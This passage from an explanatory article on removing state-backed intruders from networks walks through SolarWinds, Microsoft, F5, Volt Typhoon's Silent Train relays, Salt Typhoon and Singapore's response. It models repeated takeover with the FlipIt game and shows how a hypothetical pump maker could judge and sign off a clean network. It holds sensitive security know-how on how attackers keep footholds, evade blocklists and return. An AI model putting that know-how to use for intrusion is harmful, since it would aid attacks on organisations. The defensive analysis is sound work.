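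The company's cloud email is on neither network, so any credential the intruder added to a mail application will remain after the rebuild. The pump maker has to clean its cloud accounts separately, as the SolarWinds victims did, or open new ones.

Everything that staff move can bring the intruder with it.

| What crosses | How it can carry the intruder | Safer way to move it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff accounts | An exported list includes accounts the intruder created | Create accounts from payroll records |
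| Passwords | An employee chooses the old password again | Issue new random passwords and require a physical security key |
| Documents | A file can contain a small program that runs when someone opens it | Convert files to a format that can't hold programs |
| Databases | A scheduled task inside the database runs the intruder's commands | Export only the records and write the tasks afresh |
| Mailboxes | A rule forwards copies to an outside address | Move the messages without the rules |
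| Firewall settings | One line admits the intruder's address | Write new rules from a list of business needs |
| Laptops | Malware arrives with the machine | Wipe and reinstall each one before it connects |

Some of these methods are slow or lose something useful, such as the original format an engineer may need to edit a drawing. The company could convert its old drawings and closely inspect only the few dozen that engineers are working on.

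### When the company makes software

A software maker also has to rebuild its build system, the machines that turn source code into finished products. SolarWinds' customers installed malicious code because it arrived inside a genuine, signed update. If the intruder remained in the build system, a company could rebuild every office computer and still infect its customers with the next release.

The company can set up a new build system in the same stages, with its own logins and freshly installed tools. It can then check each release by building it on two systems with different staff and no shared passwords. If the intruder has altered one system, the two finished programs will have different hashes, and staff can stop the release.

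This works only if the same source code produces the same file every time. Many build tools insert the time, which makes every copy different, so engineers first have to remove these differences. The comparison also can't detect malicious code that is already in the source, because both systems will include it, and it doesn't help if staff have installed the same doctored tool on both. Staff still need to review the changes made to the source code since before the break-in and get the two systems' tools from independent places.

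### What the published costs include

The two Russian espionage cases, at the Bundestag and the US agencies, have the least complete figures. In a two-page guide for senior leaders, *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (March 2021), CISA warned that full eviction would be "costly, highly challenging, and complex". It told them to provide all the resources their staff needed but did not estimate the cost. The most recent case in the table is the Littleton utility in Massachusetts, which rebuilt its network after discovering Volt Typhoon in late 2023.

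| Case | Machines | Disruption | Money, and what it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco, 2012 | 30,000 wiped, by its own count; 35,000 according to Kubecka | Ten days for main internal services; five months for the whole system | CNNMoney gives no total, but it would include 50,000 hard drives |
| Sony Pictures, 2014 | 3,262 PCs and 837 servers erased | At least a week without computers; over two months to rebuild the network | About $41 million by March 2015, mainly for investigation and repair |
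| Bundestag, 2015 | Central systems compromised on a network of 20,000 computers | Four days closed, after months of limited use | Replacing every computer, which it decided against, would have cost millions of euros |
| Maersk, 2017 | 49,000 laptops and about 3,500 servers destroyed | Ten days for the main systems; five weeks for the core rebuild | $200 million to $300 million, mainly from interrupted business |
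| US agencies after SolarWinds, 2020–21 | Nine agencies targeted for closer spying | Three to five days offline, as CISA planned it | CISA gave no figure |
| Littleton, 2023–24 | One small utility's network | No harm to customers, according to its manager | More than $50,000, excluding free federal help |

Sony's figure comes from its annual report, *Form 20-F*, and only runs to 31 March 2015, about four months into a rebuild that Sony expected to take a year. Elkind noted that lawsuits and lost film profits would add to the total. Maersk's estimate comes from an earnings report described by Security Affairs and mostly reflects lost trade. CIO Dive reports that Maersk's volume fell by 20% while its systems were down.

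The cost per machine is therefore a misleading comparison. Sony's figure of about $10,000 for each computer erased is mainly the cost of repairs, while Maersk's figure of roughly $4,000 to $6,000 for each one destroyed is mainly lost business, so the difference doesn't show that a larger rebuild is cheaper per machine.

A company planning to remove a spy would learn more from Sony's figure than from Maersk's. The company can keep the old network running while it builds the new one, so it may lose little business. But it has to pay for two networks at once, and the old one stays open to the intruder until staff move off it.

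### Why companies stop halfway

Employees who can't work after a destructive attack will demand that the company finish rebuilding. Espionage leaves the old network working, so the pressure to finish fades as soon as the most important systems have moved.

Suppose the pump maker moves 55 of its 60 employees in two months. The other five use a design program that runs only on an old server, and replacing it would cost $80,000. They also need the new file server, so the IT manager sets up a trust between the two identity systems, planning to remove it in a few weeks. The new network then accepts logins that the old Active Directory has approved. An intruder who still controls the old one can log in as any of those five engineers and start exploring the new network.

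The company has moved 92% of its staff and paid for most of a rebuild, but the intruder still has a route to all 60. The directors may not see why they should spend another $80,000 when everything appears to work. Microsoft has observed that most organisations fix only what an investigation has found, which suggests that many would refuse.

The manager can avoid the trust without buying the new program right away. Each of the five engineers could keep an old computer for the design program and use a new one for everything else, passing finished drawings through the inspection computer. The intruder could still steal those engineers' new designs, so this only contains the problem. To finish the eviction, the directors need to approve the $80,000 and a shutdown date for the old network before the rebuild begins, while they are still worried about the intruder.

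## Stopping the intruder from coming back

Even if the pump maker finishes its rebuild, shuts down the old network and removes every foothold, the intruder still wants the drawings. It also knows far more about the company than it did in March, including where the drawings are, which outside firms can log in and how the IT manager chooses passwords. With that knowledge, it could break in again in an afternoon rather than after months of exploring.

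| What the intruder keeps | How it helps them return | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and keys found in mail | They log in without breaking anything | Search the stolen mail and replace every secret in it |
| A map of the network | They go straight to the most valuable server | Move important systems and close routes between them |
| Names of staff and suppliers | They write convincing messages or come in through a supplier | Confirm unusual requests by phone and limit each supplier's access |
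| Source code | They look for flaws that nobody else knows about | Find and fix the flaws first |
| Notes on the investigation | They avoid whatever gave them away | Look for them in new ways |

The company can replace a password in minutes, but source code may help an intruder for as long as customers use the product.

### Secrets in old mail: Microsoft

In late November 2023 the group behind SolarWinds got into an old test account at Microsoft by password spraying (trying a few common passwords on many accounts). Microsoft discovered the intrusion on 12 January 2024 (Microsoft, 2024). By then the intruders had used the account's permissions to read the mail of some senior leaders and of security and legal staff, looking first for what Microsoft knew about them. Microsoft had no evidence at that point that they had reached its source code or its customers' systems.

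In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group was using information from the stolen mail to get, or try to get, into more systems, and had reached some source code repositories and internal systems. The group was also trying passwords and other secrets that customers had emailed to Microsoft. It had increased some of its password spraying as much as tenfold between January and February. Microsoft had still found no evidence that the group had compromised the systems Microsoft hosts for customers.

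Neither account shows whether Microsoft had removed the group completely in January, so the intruders may also have kept some access. But closing the test account would not have been enough, because the mail contained other ways in.

Finding those secrets took a long time. The directive *ED 24-02*, which CISA (2024) made public on 11 April, required affected federal agencies to replace any exposed credentials immediately and check how those credentials had been used. Agencies also had to identify everything in their stolen correspondence by 30 April, 109 days after Microsoft discovered the intruders. Microsoft was still notifying more customers in mid-2024, according to CIO Dive.

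The pump maker should therefore search its mail for passwords as part of the eviction. If the IT manager emailed the firewall password to a contractor, the intruder may have a copy. The contractor's mailbox has one too, so the company also has to ask its suppliers which passwords they hold. It would be safer to share passwords through a system that makes them expire, because an intruder reading last year's messages can't use a password that lasted a day.

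### Source code and unfixed flaws: F5

F5's BIG-IP products direct traffic to an organisation's servers and control who can reach them. Unit 42's *Threat Brief* counted more than 600,000 internet-facing hosts behind BIG-IP systems. On 9 August 2025, F5 discovered that state-backed intruders had long-term access to its network, according to SiliconANGLE's *F5 says nation-state actor breached internal systems, stole BIG-IP development files* (2025). The intruders had copied part of BIG-IP's source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet disclosed.

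F5 disclosed the theft on 15 October. The US Justice Department had asked it to wait, according to RH-ISAC's *F5 States Threat Actors Accessed Undisclosed BIG-IP Flaws and Source Code*. For those 67 days, the intruders had information about the flaws while customers did not know that anyone had stolen it. An earlier announcement could have prompted customers to restrict access to their BIG-IP systems, but it would also have encouraged other attackers to look for the flaws before fixes were ready.

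BeyondMachines reported that F5 released fixes for 44 flaws, including the stolen ones, on the day of the announcement. The delay was probably less dangerous than it sounds. Arctic Wolf's *F5 BIG-IP Source Code Containing Undisclosed Vulnerabilities Stolen by Nation-State Threat Actor* notes that most of the stolen flaws could only disrupt a service, and none was critical or let an attacker run commands remotely. F5 also said it had no evidence that anyone had used the stolen information in attacks.

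The stolen list of flaws became much less useful once F5 released fixes, at least against customers who installed them. But the intruders can still search the stolen source code for flaws that F5 has missed. Constantin (2026) reported in *F5 fixes actively exploited zero-day flaw in BIG-IP APM* that in September 2026 attackers were exploiting a critical BIG-IP flaw before F5 had fixed it. The timing doesn't connect that flaw to the theft, since attackers had found serious flaws in BIG-IP before the theft too.

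The intruders also took configuration details belonging to a small number of customers. Even if those customers were never broken into themselves, the intruders now know how part of their networks is set up.

F5 told its regulator that it "believes its containment actions have been successful", according to *Cyber giant F5 Networks says government hackers had ‘long-term’ access* (Whittaker, 2025). Containment is a weaker claim than eviction, although companies often use the word loosely. F5 had better evidence that its products were safe. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that independent reviewers found no sign of tampering with the code or the systems that build it. Such tampering could have put a foothold in F5's next update, as it did with Orion.

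### The takedown of Volt Typhoon's routers

Blocking Chinese addresses would not stop Volt Typhoon from reconnecting, because its operators used a relay network, a chain of hijacked devices that hides where traffic comes from. Their KV botnet consisted mostly of hacked Cisco and Netgear routers, according to The Washington Times (2026). A utility under attack would see a connection from an ordinary router.

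US authorities disrupted thousands of these routers around the turn of 2024. Lumen, which had tracked the botnet, helped with the investigation and notified victims. Lumen's *Silent Train* (2026) calls the operation a major blow to the group. But in November 2023, shortly before this first disruption, Lumen had already seen the group regularly using a replacement, which it calls Silent Train. The group used Silent Train more after a second disruption.

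The authorities had therefore removed one of the group's routes while the group was building a better one. The takedown may still have been worthwhile, since it took thousands of routers from the group and probably interrupted some operations. Nobody outside the group can say how many operations were interrupted, or whether the group would have moved to Silent Train as quickly without the pressure.

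### Silent Train

The KV botnet was a standing collection of routers, so investigators could map it and disrupt many of the routers at once. With the Silent Train method, the operators build a new chain of hacked devices whenever they need one. They connect through it to one target, then clean up and abandon it. Zetter (2026) reports in *Silent Train* that they use each chain only once, even if they later return to the same target.

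Michael Horka, Lumen's lead researcher, told Kapko that the group could rebuild a chain from different devices in less than two minutes. Sessions lasted about four hours on average. The operators have exploited more than 27 classes of device, and reserved particular types for particular positions in the chain. The last device was often a home router in the United States, partly to get past filters that treat foreign addresses as suspicious, according to *Reputation Radar #18* (2026), a security company's newsletter.

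Lumen's warnings to hundreds of victims over three years led to investigations that uncovered four confirmed zero-day campaigns and one likely one, all aimed at management platforms or similar systems. Zorz (2026), in *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network*, lists the products:

- Versa Director, Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN and VeloCloud Orchestrator, which manage the connections between an organisation's sites
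- N-able N-central, which outside IT firms use to manage their customers' computers
- Quest KACE, which manages an organisation's own computers and is the likely but unconfirmed case

An intruder who takes over such a platform doesn't need to work through the network one machine at a time. Investigators found that the intruders had stolen credentials, used the platforms' own file-transfer and remote-control functions, and run web shells that existed only in memory. In several cases they also erased or altered logs.

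The group could keep its access for years even though its visits were short. Horka told Zetter that it copied credentials for long-term access, details of how networks were organised, and documents about military operations. An intruder with this information can leave nothing on the network and come back months later, perhaps through a flaw the manufacturer hasn't discovered.

Lumen carries a lot of internet traffic, so its researchers can see connections between hijacked devices that most investigators can't. But it also sells security services, so it benefits when customers take this threat seriously. It has not named the victims, and outsiders can't check its count or most of its reasons for attributing the activity to Volt Typhoon.

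Some of the findings have outside support. Manufacturers have acknowledged the flaws behind the four confirmed campaigns. Cisco's researchers also described a group that exploited the Cisco flaw and whose infrastructure "overlaps considerably" with Silent Train, according to Zorz. They track the group under a different name, so their work supports the link but doesn't prove that both companies are watching the same people. Cisco's group installed malware that kept its access to the controllers and stole encryption keys, which shows that operators in this cluster sometimes leave malware behind.

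### Why blocking addresses doesn't keep them out

After an eviction, blocking every address the intruder used would do little to stop Silent Train from returning to the pump maker, though it takes little effort and is occasionally useful. If a security company spots a hostile address and adds it to a shared blocklist 24 hours later, an average session would have ended 20 hours before the listing, and the next one would come through other devices. The blocked address may belong to a family whose router the intruders have already abandoned, and the block could stop an engineer in that household from working from home.

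Authorities have a similar problem on a larger scale. Horka said that Silent Train is hard to disrupt because "there isn't one network to take down". Lumen has also tracked a supplier that provides shared relay infrastructure to Chinese espionage groups. If several groups use the same relays, a defender can't reliably tell from an address whether the old intruder has returned or a new one has arrived.

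The pump maker can instead use checks that don't depend on the address. Its firewall can accept connections only from company laptops holding a key that nobody can copy, and require each employee to use a physical security key. An intruder connecting through an American home router would then fail just as one connecting directly from China would.

This doesn't help if a flaw lets the intruder bypass the login, and prompt patching can't stop a zero-day. The company should therefore take its management platform off the internet, so that outsiders can't send it anything. Lumen recommends reducing internet exposure, patching quickly, tightening access and preserving logs. If an outside firm manages the pump maker's computers, that firm has to take its own platform off the internet too.

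### FlipIt: a game of repeated takeover

If intruders keep returning, a defender needs to know how often to clean up. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013), first published online in 2012, describes a game that models this problem. Three of the four researchers worked for RSA, a security company that suffered a serious break-in in 2011.

An attacker and a defender play a game for control of one resource, such as a password, a server or a whole network. Either can take control at any time by making a move. The attacker's move is a break-in, and the defender's is a reset that removes the attacker completely. Neither sees the other's moves, so the defender may reset a clean network or unknowingly leave an intruder in control for weeks. Each player's score is the share of time they spend in control, minus a penalty for the moves they make.

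In the simplest version, both players move at fixed intervals, starting at a random time. Suppose the defender resets d times a year and the attacker breaks in a times a year, where a is no larger than d. The attacker's share of the time follows in three steps:

1. The time between resets is 1/d years, and the chance of a break-in during any one of these intervals is a/d.
2. A break-in is equally likely at any point in the interval, so on average the attacker controls half of it.
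3. The attacker's share is therefore a/d × 1/2, or a/(2d).

With monthly resets and yearly break-ins, the attacker controls the network 1/(2 × 12) of the time, or about 4%, which is some 15 days a year.

The result depends on the attacker not knowing when the resets happen. But an intruder with a stolen password can detect a reset when the password stops working. An attacker who breaks in just after a monthly reset keeps control for a full month, and one who can do this every month has control almost all the time.

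A defender can prevent this by choosing reset times at random, so that knowing the date of the last reset doesn't help the intruder predict the next. *FlipThem*, by Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, gives a formula for this case, which I used to calculate the last column below.

| Resets and break-ins | Attacker doesn't know the schedule | Attacker strikes just after a reset | Resets at random times, same average rate |
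|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly resets, yearly break-ins | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Monthly resets, yearly break-ins | 4% | 8% | 8% |
| Monthly resets, monthly break-ins | 50% | Nearly 100% | 63% |
| Yearly resets, monthly break-ins | 96% | Nearly 100% | 96% |

Resetting at random times helps most when the attacker can break in about as often as the defender resets. If the attacker breaks in only once a year, random resets are no better than a fixed schedule, and they double the attacker's share of time in control if the attacker didn't know that schedule.

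Van Dijk and colleagues also showed that frequent resets can make an attacker give up. With monthly resets, a break-in at a random time gives the attacker half a month of control on average. If that isn't worth the resources a break-in takes, the attacker does better to stop. This might discourage a criminal who wants to rent out hacked computers, but it is less likely to discourage Volt Typhoon's operators, who have used several zero-days against management platforms and can replace a relay chain in two minutes.

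### When a reset misses something

The 4% figure assumes that every reset removes the attacker. If each monthly reset instead has a 20% chance of missing a foothold, as the pump maker assumed after three weeks of scoping, a break-in lasts on average half a month until the first reset, plus a quarter of a month because some resets fail. The attacker's share then rises to about 6%, or to about 17% if the chance of missing a foothold is 60%.

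Even these figures are too optimistic, because they assume that each reset has an independent chance of success. A company that follows the same procedure every month will miss the same things each time. If the pump maker changes its passwords and rebuilds its servers but never checks the firewall's settings, the rogue rule will survive all 12 resets. The intruder then has access all year, while the formula still gives 4%.

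Suppose one break-in in five leaves a foothold that the routine never touches. With one break-in a year, the chance that the intruder has gained permanent access is 20% after one year and 67% after five (1 − 0.8⁵). Doubling the number of resets doesn't change this. The company would do better to keep up the usual work and also vary what it checks, for example by rebuilding the firewall one month and reviewing its suppliers' access the next.

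A reset can also fail if the intruder controls the system that carries it out. Staff have to clean the management platform before they use it to reinstall laptops, just as they have to clean the backup server before using it in a rebuild.

An intruder may need only one part of a network. In *FlipThem*, Laszka and colleagues extended the game to several resources. Suppose the pump maker resets its file server, identity system, firewall and management platform monthly but on unrelated dates, and an attacker breaks into each once a year. The attacker controls each system about 4% of the time, but controls at least one of the four 16% of the time. Resetting all four on the same day lowers this only to 15%. Same-day resets help much more in practice because, unlike in the game, a real intruder can use one uncleaned system to retake the others.

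### What the pump maker can afford

Monthly resets would be impractical if each were a full eviction. CISA estimates that an eviction takes a network offline for three to five days, so 12 would take 36 to 60 days a year, or 10% to 16% of the time. The company would be without its network for longer than the intruder was expected to control it. One full eviction a year is more realistic, but the intruder would still control the network half the time if it broke in once a year.

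Van Dijk and colleagues therefore recommend making resets easier. Replacing a virtual machine with a clean copy takes less work than rebuilding a physical server, and software can change many passwords automatically. The pump maker could do both every week without going offline, and keep full evictions for when it finds evidence of an intruder.

It can also reduce the number of break-ins. In the formula, halving a has the same effect as doubling d. Taking the management platform off the internet is mostly a one-off job, while extra resets cost money every month.

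The formula is a poor guide to losses from theft because it treats every day of control as equally valuable. An intruder could copy all of the pump maker's drawings in one four-hour session and gain little from the other 14 days. The formula works better for an intruder waiting for a crisis. If the date of the crisis is unrelated to the date of the break-in, an intruder with control 4% of the time has a 4% chance of having access when the crisis comes. But a government that plans the crisis can raise that chance by telling its hackers to break in the week before.

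The company can at least make it risky for the intruder to reuse old credentials. It could create an account on the new network with the same name and password as the one the intruder added to the old management platform, give it no privileges, and set an alarm for any login. No employee has any reason to use that account, so a login would almost certainly mean the intruder was back. The alarm won't catch someone who suspects a trap or returns through a new flaw, but it costs almost nothing to keep running.

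## Judging whether the network is clean

In the year since the pump maker evicted the intruder, nobody has tried to log in to the company's decoy account. The intruder may have gone for good, or may still have a foothold and no reason to use it yet. Neither case would trigger an alert, so the directors can't tell what the lack of alerts means until they know what the company's monitoring would have caught.

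### Evidence from weakest to strongest

This table ranks five kinds of evidence by how much they help against a patient spy. A lack of visible activity would rank higher if the intruder were copying files every day.

| Evidence | What it supports | How a foothold could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | An active intruder has probably gone | The intruder is waiting, or is on a device that nobody monitors |
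| A completed checklist | Staff did the work they planned | The plan left something out, or staff did the steps in the wrong order |
| An independent hunt that finds nothing | The places the hunters searched are probably clean | It is somewhere they couldn't search, or it is a copied key |
| A verified rebuild | The old footholds on replaced systems are gone | It came across with the data, or a supplier still has it |
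| Intelligence from the intruder's side | The operators have lost their access, or still have it | A different team holds the access |

A completed checklist ranks low as evidence because staff can finish every task and still fail, as the pump maker's IT manager did by changing the signing key before removing the backdoor. It becomes better evidence when someone who didn't do the work tests the results by trying the old passwords, presenting the old certificate to the cloud provider, and comparing the list of accounts with the payroll. Spot checks aren't enough, because if staff forgot to rebuild three of 60 laptops, a random check of ten would miss all three 57% of the time.

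Intelligence collected on the intruders doesn't depend on what defenders can see in their own network. Seeing the operators try their old access, fail and give up would be better evidence of a clean network than any hunt could provide. But few victims get such intelligence, and an agency that has it may keep it secret to protect the source. It is also much better at proving that an eviction failed than that it succeeded. A single message can prove that the operators still have access, but finding no such message may only mean that the agency is monitoring the wrong people.

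### What a year of silence is worth

Suppose 1,000 companies have each finished an eviction, and 300 of them (30%) still have a foothold they don't know about. If all 300 intruders are active, monitoring might have a 20% chance of catching each one in any given month. The chance of missing one for a whole year is then 0.8¹², or about 7%, so about 21 of the 300 go undetected. The 700 clean companies also detect nothing, which makes 721 companies with no detections. Each of those has a 21/721, or about 3%, chance of still having a foothold.

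If all 300 footholds are dormant, monitoring might have only a 1% chance a month of exposing each one. The chance of missing one for a year is then 0.99¹², or about 89%, which leaves 266 undetected. A network where monitoring has found nothing that year therefore has a 266/966, or about 28%, chance of still containing a foothold. Lowering that to 3% would take 22 years without a detection.

| Quiet months | Any foothold is active | Any foothold is dormant | Equally likely to be either |
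|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 18% | 29% | 24% |
| 12 | 3% | 28% | 17% |
| 24 | 0.2% | 25% | 14% |
| 60 | Under 0.1% | 19% | 10% |

A company doesn't know which kind it faces, so the last column is the most realistic. Nearly all of the 17% that remains after a year comes from dormant footholds, because a year of silence mainly rules out the intruders who were easiest to catch.

The calculation assumes that the monitoring works equally well every month. If the foothold is on a device that the monitoring doesn't cover, the chance stays at 30% however long the company waits. The detection rates are also guesses until someone measures them. The pump maker could hire testers to plant 20 harmless footholds, such as unused accounts and extra firewall rules, without telling the staff who watch the alarms. If the staff notice four in a month, the monthly detection rate is about 20%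 for footholds of that kind, though a foreign intelligence service may hide its own better.

Searching is usually a better use of money than waiting. If a hunt that would find 60% of dormant footholds finds nothing, the chance that one is present falls from 30% to 15%, which is lower than after five quiet years. Such a hunt would find nothing at 820 companies, including 120 of the 300 that have footholds.

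### Is Salt Typhoon still inside?

In early December 2024, US officials confirmed that Salt Typhoon still had access to American networks, Axios reported. They also said it was "impossible" to predict when the group would be fully evicted, according to a letter in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Seeks Digital Forensics Expert's Assessments of AT&T and Verizon Network Security* (2025). Later that month, two of the country's three largest carriers issued reassuring statements.

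AT&T said, "We detect no activity by nation-state actors in our networks at this time." Fortune's *AT&T says its network is now clear after Salt Typhoon hack* (2024) also quotes the company as saying it was still "monitoring and remediating" its networks. Verizon said that it had contained the incident, that it had not detected the intruders "for some time", and that an independent security firm, which it didn't name, had confirmed the containment. Cybersecurity Dive reported that both carriers said they had evicted the group, but neither statement it quoted contains that claim. Experts told CyberScoop that the carriers' statements were full of legal language and described a single point in time.

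According to Security Affairs' *Lumen reports that it has locked out the Salt Typhoon group*, a Lumen spokesman made the stronger claim that an independent forensic analysis had confirmed the company ejected the intruders.

The White House was more cautious than the carriers. Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser, said officials would feel more confident about eviction once the companies had made their networks defensible. That is a stricter standard because a company can remove every foothold and still be easy to enter again. According to Cybersecurity Dive, she also said that the intruders had erased logs and that many companies had kept too few. Finding no sign of an intruder on such a network is weaker evidence that it is clean, because there are fewer records in which an intruder could show up.

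The FBI's Brett Leatherman said in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI awaits signal that Salt Typhoon is fully excised from telecom firms* (2025) that Salt Typhoon was "largely contained". The bureau was waiting for the carriers to say whether they had fully removed the group. Some carriers that believed they had contained it were still watching for it to resurface and looking for other entry points it might have prepared.

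Later, as head of the FBI's cyber division, Leatherman described the intruders as "dormant" in the networks and "locked into the location they're in", according to CyberScoop's *Top FBI cyber official*. That implies they were still there. If investigators could see the footholds, it is unclear why the carriers hadn't removed them, unless someone had chosen to keep watching. If not, investigators were inferring dormancy from a lack of detected activity. A dormant foothold still matters because, as Leatherman also warned, intruders can turn access they gained for spying to destructive use.

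In December 2025 Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, told reporters he believed the Salt Typhoon intruders were "still inside". He described conflicting assessments from intelligence agencies (Washington Examiner, *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack 'still inside' government*, 2025). Some parts of the government thought the intruders were out but, he said, "have not shown us". Others reported only that they had no recent evidence of data theft.

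Official statements since then have been about the threat in general. In February 2026 the FBI's Michael Machtinger called it "still very, very much ongoing", according to CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026). In September, Starks (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* that federal officials had repeatedly given the same warning. Both statements would be true even if the group had left every American carrier and was trying to get back in.

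| Who, and when | Claim | Could it be true if a dormant foothold remains? |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T, December 2024 | It detects no activity | Yes |
| Verizon, December 2024 | It has contained the incident | Yes |
| Lumen, January 2025 | It has ejected the intruders | Not if the foothold is in Lumen's network |
| FBI, 2025 | The intruders are largely contained and dormant | Yes |
| Some agencies, according to Warner, 2025 | The intruders are out | No |
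| Warner, December 2025 | The intruders are still inside | Yes |
| FBI, February 2026 | The threat is ongoing | Yes |

Most of these claims therefore don't conflict. AT&T could have detected nothing and Verizon could have contained the incident even if the FBI was right that intruders lay dormant. The main disagreement is between government officials who think the intruders are out and those who, like Warner, think they aren't.

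Even that disagreement may arise partly because some people mean one carrier and others mean all of them. The government counted nine victims among American telecommunications companies. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the intruders still have a foothold in each one, independently of the others. Each company could honestly say it was 90% sure its network was clean, yet the chance that the intruders were still in at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%.

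On the public evidence, a foothold more likely than not survived somewhere in 2025. The networks were huge, the logs were poor, and the FBI described the intruders as dormant. But nobody has published evidence of a surviving foothold at a named carrier, and there is even less public evidence for 2026.

### The reports the carriers withheld

Outsiders might have been able to settle part of this by reading the carriers' evidence. In June 2025 Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, requested it from AT&T and Verizon. In her letter to Verizon, she asked for its remediation plan, a list of the weaknesses that had let the intruders in and which of them it had fixed, and the documents behind its conclusion that the activity had stopped (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025).

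Both carriers confirmed that Mandiant had assessed their networks but refused to hand over its reports. Cantwell then asked Mandiant for them. According to Cantwell (2026), the carriers apparently intervened and claimed attorney-client privilege, which neither had mentioned when the senator's staff first asked for the reports. In February 2026 Cantwell called for a hearing with both chief executives, arguing that the companies were "either unwilling or unable" to show that their networks were secure.

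The carriers' refusal to share the reports is weak evidence that the intruders remain. A frank report on a carrier's weaknesses would be useful to Salt Typhoon and to customers who wanted to sue, so even a carrier with a clean network would have reasons to withhold it. But those reasons apply more to publishing the reports than to letting a few senators read them in private. Until someone independent reads them, the public has only the carriers' summaries of what their own contractor found.

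### Singapore's operation

Singapore's government took a larger part in cleaning up its carriers' networks. The intruder was UNC3886, which officials call an advanced persistent threat, the usual term for a skilled and often state-backed group. They did not name a country behind it.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Largest Multi-Agency Cyber Operation Mounted to Counter Threat* (2026) reports that the group attacked all four of the country's main carriers: M1, SIMBA Telecom, Singtel and StarHub. In one case it used a zero-day to get past a firewall and copied a small amount of technical data. In another it used rootkits, malware that hides itself and other programs from the operating system, so defenders had to check the networks comprehensively. It also reached some critical systems but did not get far enough to disrupt services. Investigators found no evidence that the group had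 taken customers' records.

The carriers noticed the intruders themselves and alerted the authorities. More than 100 defenders from six government agencies worked with the carriers for over eleven months. The Star's *Singapore mounts largest cybersecurity op against UNC3886, more than 100 cyberdefenders activated* (2026) dates the start to March 2025, so the operation must still have been running, or barely over, when officials described it on 9 February 2026. Too little time had passed for an absence of detected activity to be good evidence that the intruders were gone.

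The officials were therefore careful about what they claimed. The agency said defenders had closed the group's access points, expanded monitoring and helped to contain the attacks "so far", but it did not say they had evicted the group. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo*, Teo (2026) said the operation had "managed, for now, to limit the attackers' activities" and warned that such groups would keep trying to "regain a firmer foothold". The word "firmer" could mean that the intruders still had a weak foothold, although it may just be loose phrasing.

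Outsiders could check almost none of this. The officials named no independent reviewer and did not say when defenders had closed the last access point. The doctrine that guided the response is classified, and MDDI (2026), the ministry responsible, told parliament that it does not disclose every cyberattack.

Even so, Singapore's account is more useful than the American carriers' because its agencies worked inside the networks, so the government didn't rely on the carriers to tell it whether the intruders had gone. The government also claimed only containment and said the fight was continuing. Singapore later decided to add guidance on threat hunting and simulated attacks to its rules for critical infrastructure, according to Telecompaper's *Singapore to update critical infrastructure rules and introduce cloud code*.

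### Writing the sign-off

An eviction needs a written decision to stop treating the network as compromised. After SolarWinds, CISA required the worst-affected agencies to report to it what they had done, what they had left incomplete and how much risk they thought remained. It also warned that discoveries during the work could add tasks.

The pump maker's sign-off could look like this:

| Part | Entry |
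|---|---|
| Conclusion | We have rebuilt the network and removed every foothold we know of. We have seen no sign of the intruder since 1 October. |
| Steps completed | New identity system; 58 of 60 laptops rebuilt; signing key changed twice; suppliers' passwords replaced. A second person tested each one. |
| Steps not completed | Two laptops belong to staff on leave, and we have blocked them. The old design server runs in isolation until 31 March. |
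| Blind spots | We have no logs from before 11 April. Nobody has examined our IT contractor's network. |
| Remaining risk | We put the chance of a surviving foothold at 10%, and it could be anywhere from 5% to 20%. The likeliest harm is theft of new designs. |
| Accountable person | The managing director accepts this risk. The IT manager will finish the open steps by the dates given. |
| Reopen the case if | Anyone uses the decoy account, a login appears in the cloud with no match on our own servers, or our contractor reports a break-in. |
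| Expiry | We will review this decision in 12 months even if nothing happens. |

The 10% figure is a judgement, but it is more useful than "low", which one director may read as 1% and another as 20%. The managing director should sign because the IT manager would otherwise be approving their own work, and may not have the authority to take the company offline again.

The conditions for reopening an investigation need to cover events outside the company. Microsoft described three more of the SolarWinds intruders' tools months after victims had begun cleaning up, so any victim that had already declared its network clean needed to search again. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, a Homeland Security memo reported that Salt Typhoon had taken administrators' credentials and network diagrams from one state's Army National Guard. These could help the group enter the Guard's networks in other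 states, so those states had a reason to check their networks again even if they had received no alerts.

### Who should certify it

The victim knows its network best but has the most to gain from declaring the incident over, since an unresolved breach worries customers and investors. A contractor has the skills and has seen the same intruder elsewhere, but the victim chooses it, pays it and may control who reads its report. A contractor that sells monitoring can also profit from finding that the danger continues.

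Governments can compare victims and may have intelligence that nobody else has, but their own interests can affect what they disclose. Gallagher reported that CISA fought to keep its 2022 report on telephone security secret. An agency that is watching an intruder may also not want the victim to act. Teo said in the same speech that businesses may avoid Singapore if they are unsure whether its systems are clean, which gives its government a reason to sound reassuring.

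In the United States, the FBI was waiting for the carriers to say whether the intruders had gone, and the carriers were relying on a contractor they had hired. Debra Jordan, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission's security bureau, told senators that carriers would probably not do enough without a "strong verification regime".

Neither of the American proposals would establish whether a carrier has evicted its intruders. In January 2025 the commission adopted rules that would have made carriers certify every year that they had a plan for managing cybersecurity risks, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*. It scrapped them that November, calling them ineffective and legally flawed. In September 2026 Warner, who had criticised that decision, and the Republican senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill for voluntary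 best practices. Carriers could choose to have an independent assessor certify that they follow them. Cruz argues that fixed federal rules quickly go out of date. But even if a carrier had an excellent plan or followed every recommended practice, intruders could still have a foothold in its network from 2023.

It would be better if the regulator chose the hunters and the carrier paid them, so that the hunters couldn't lose the contract over an unwelcome finding. They would report to both in confidence, and any agency with intelligence that contradicted their findings would have to tell the regulator. A senior executive would then sign the statement of remaining risk, and the regulator would publish a short version giving the date, the parts of the network that the hunters couldn't examine and whether they had found anything.

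The pump maker has no such regulator, but the waterworks that buy its pumps can ask to see its sign-off, and they should be wary if the sign-off lists no blind spots.

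## What a frontier AI developer would have to clean

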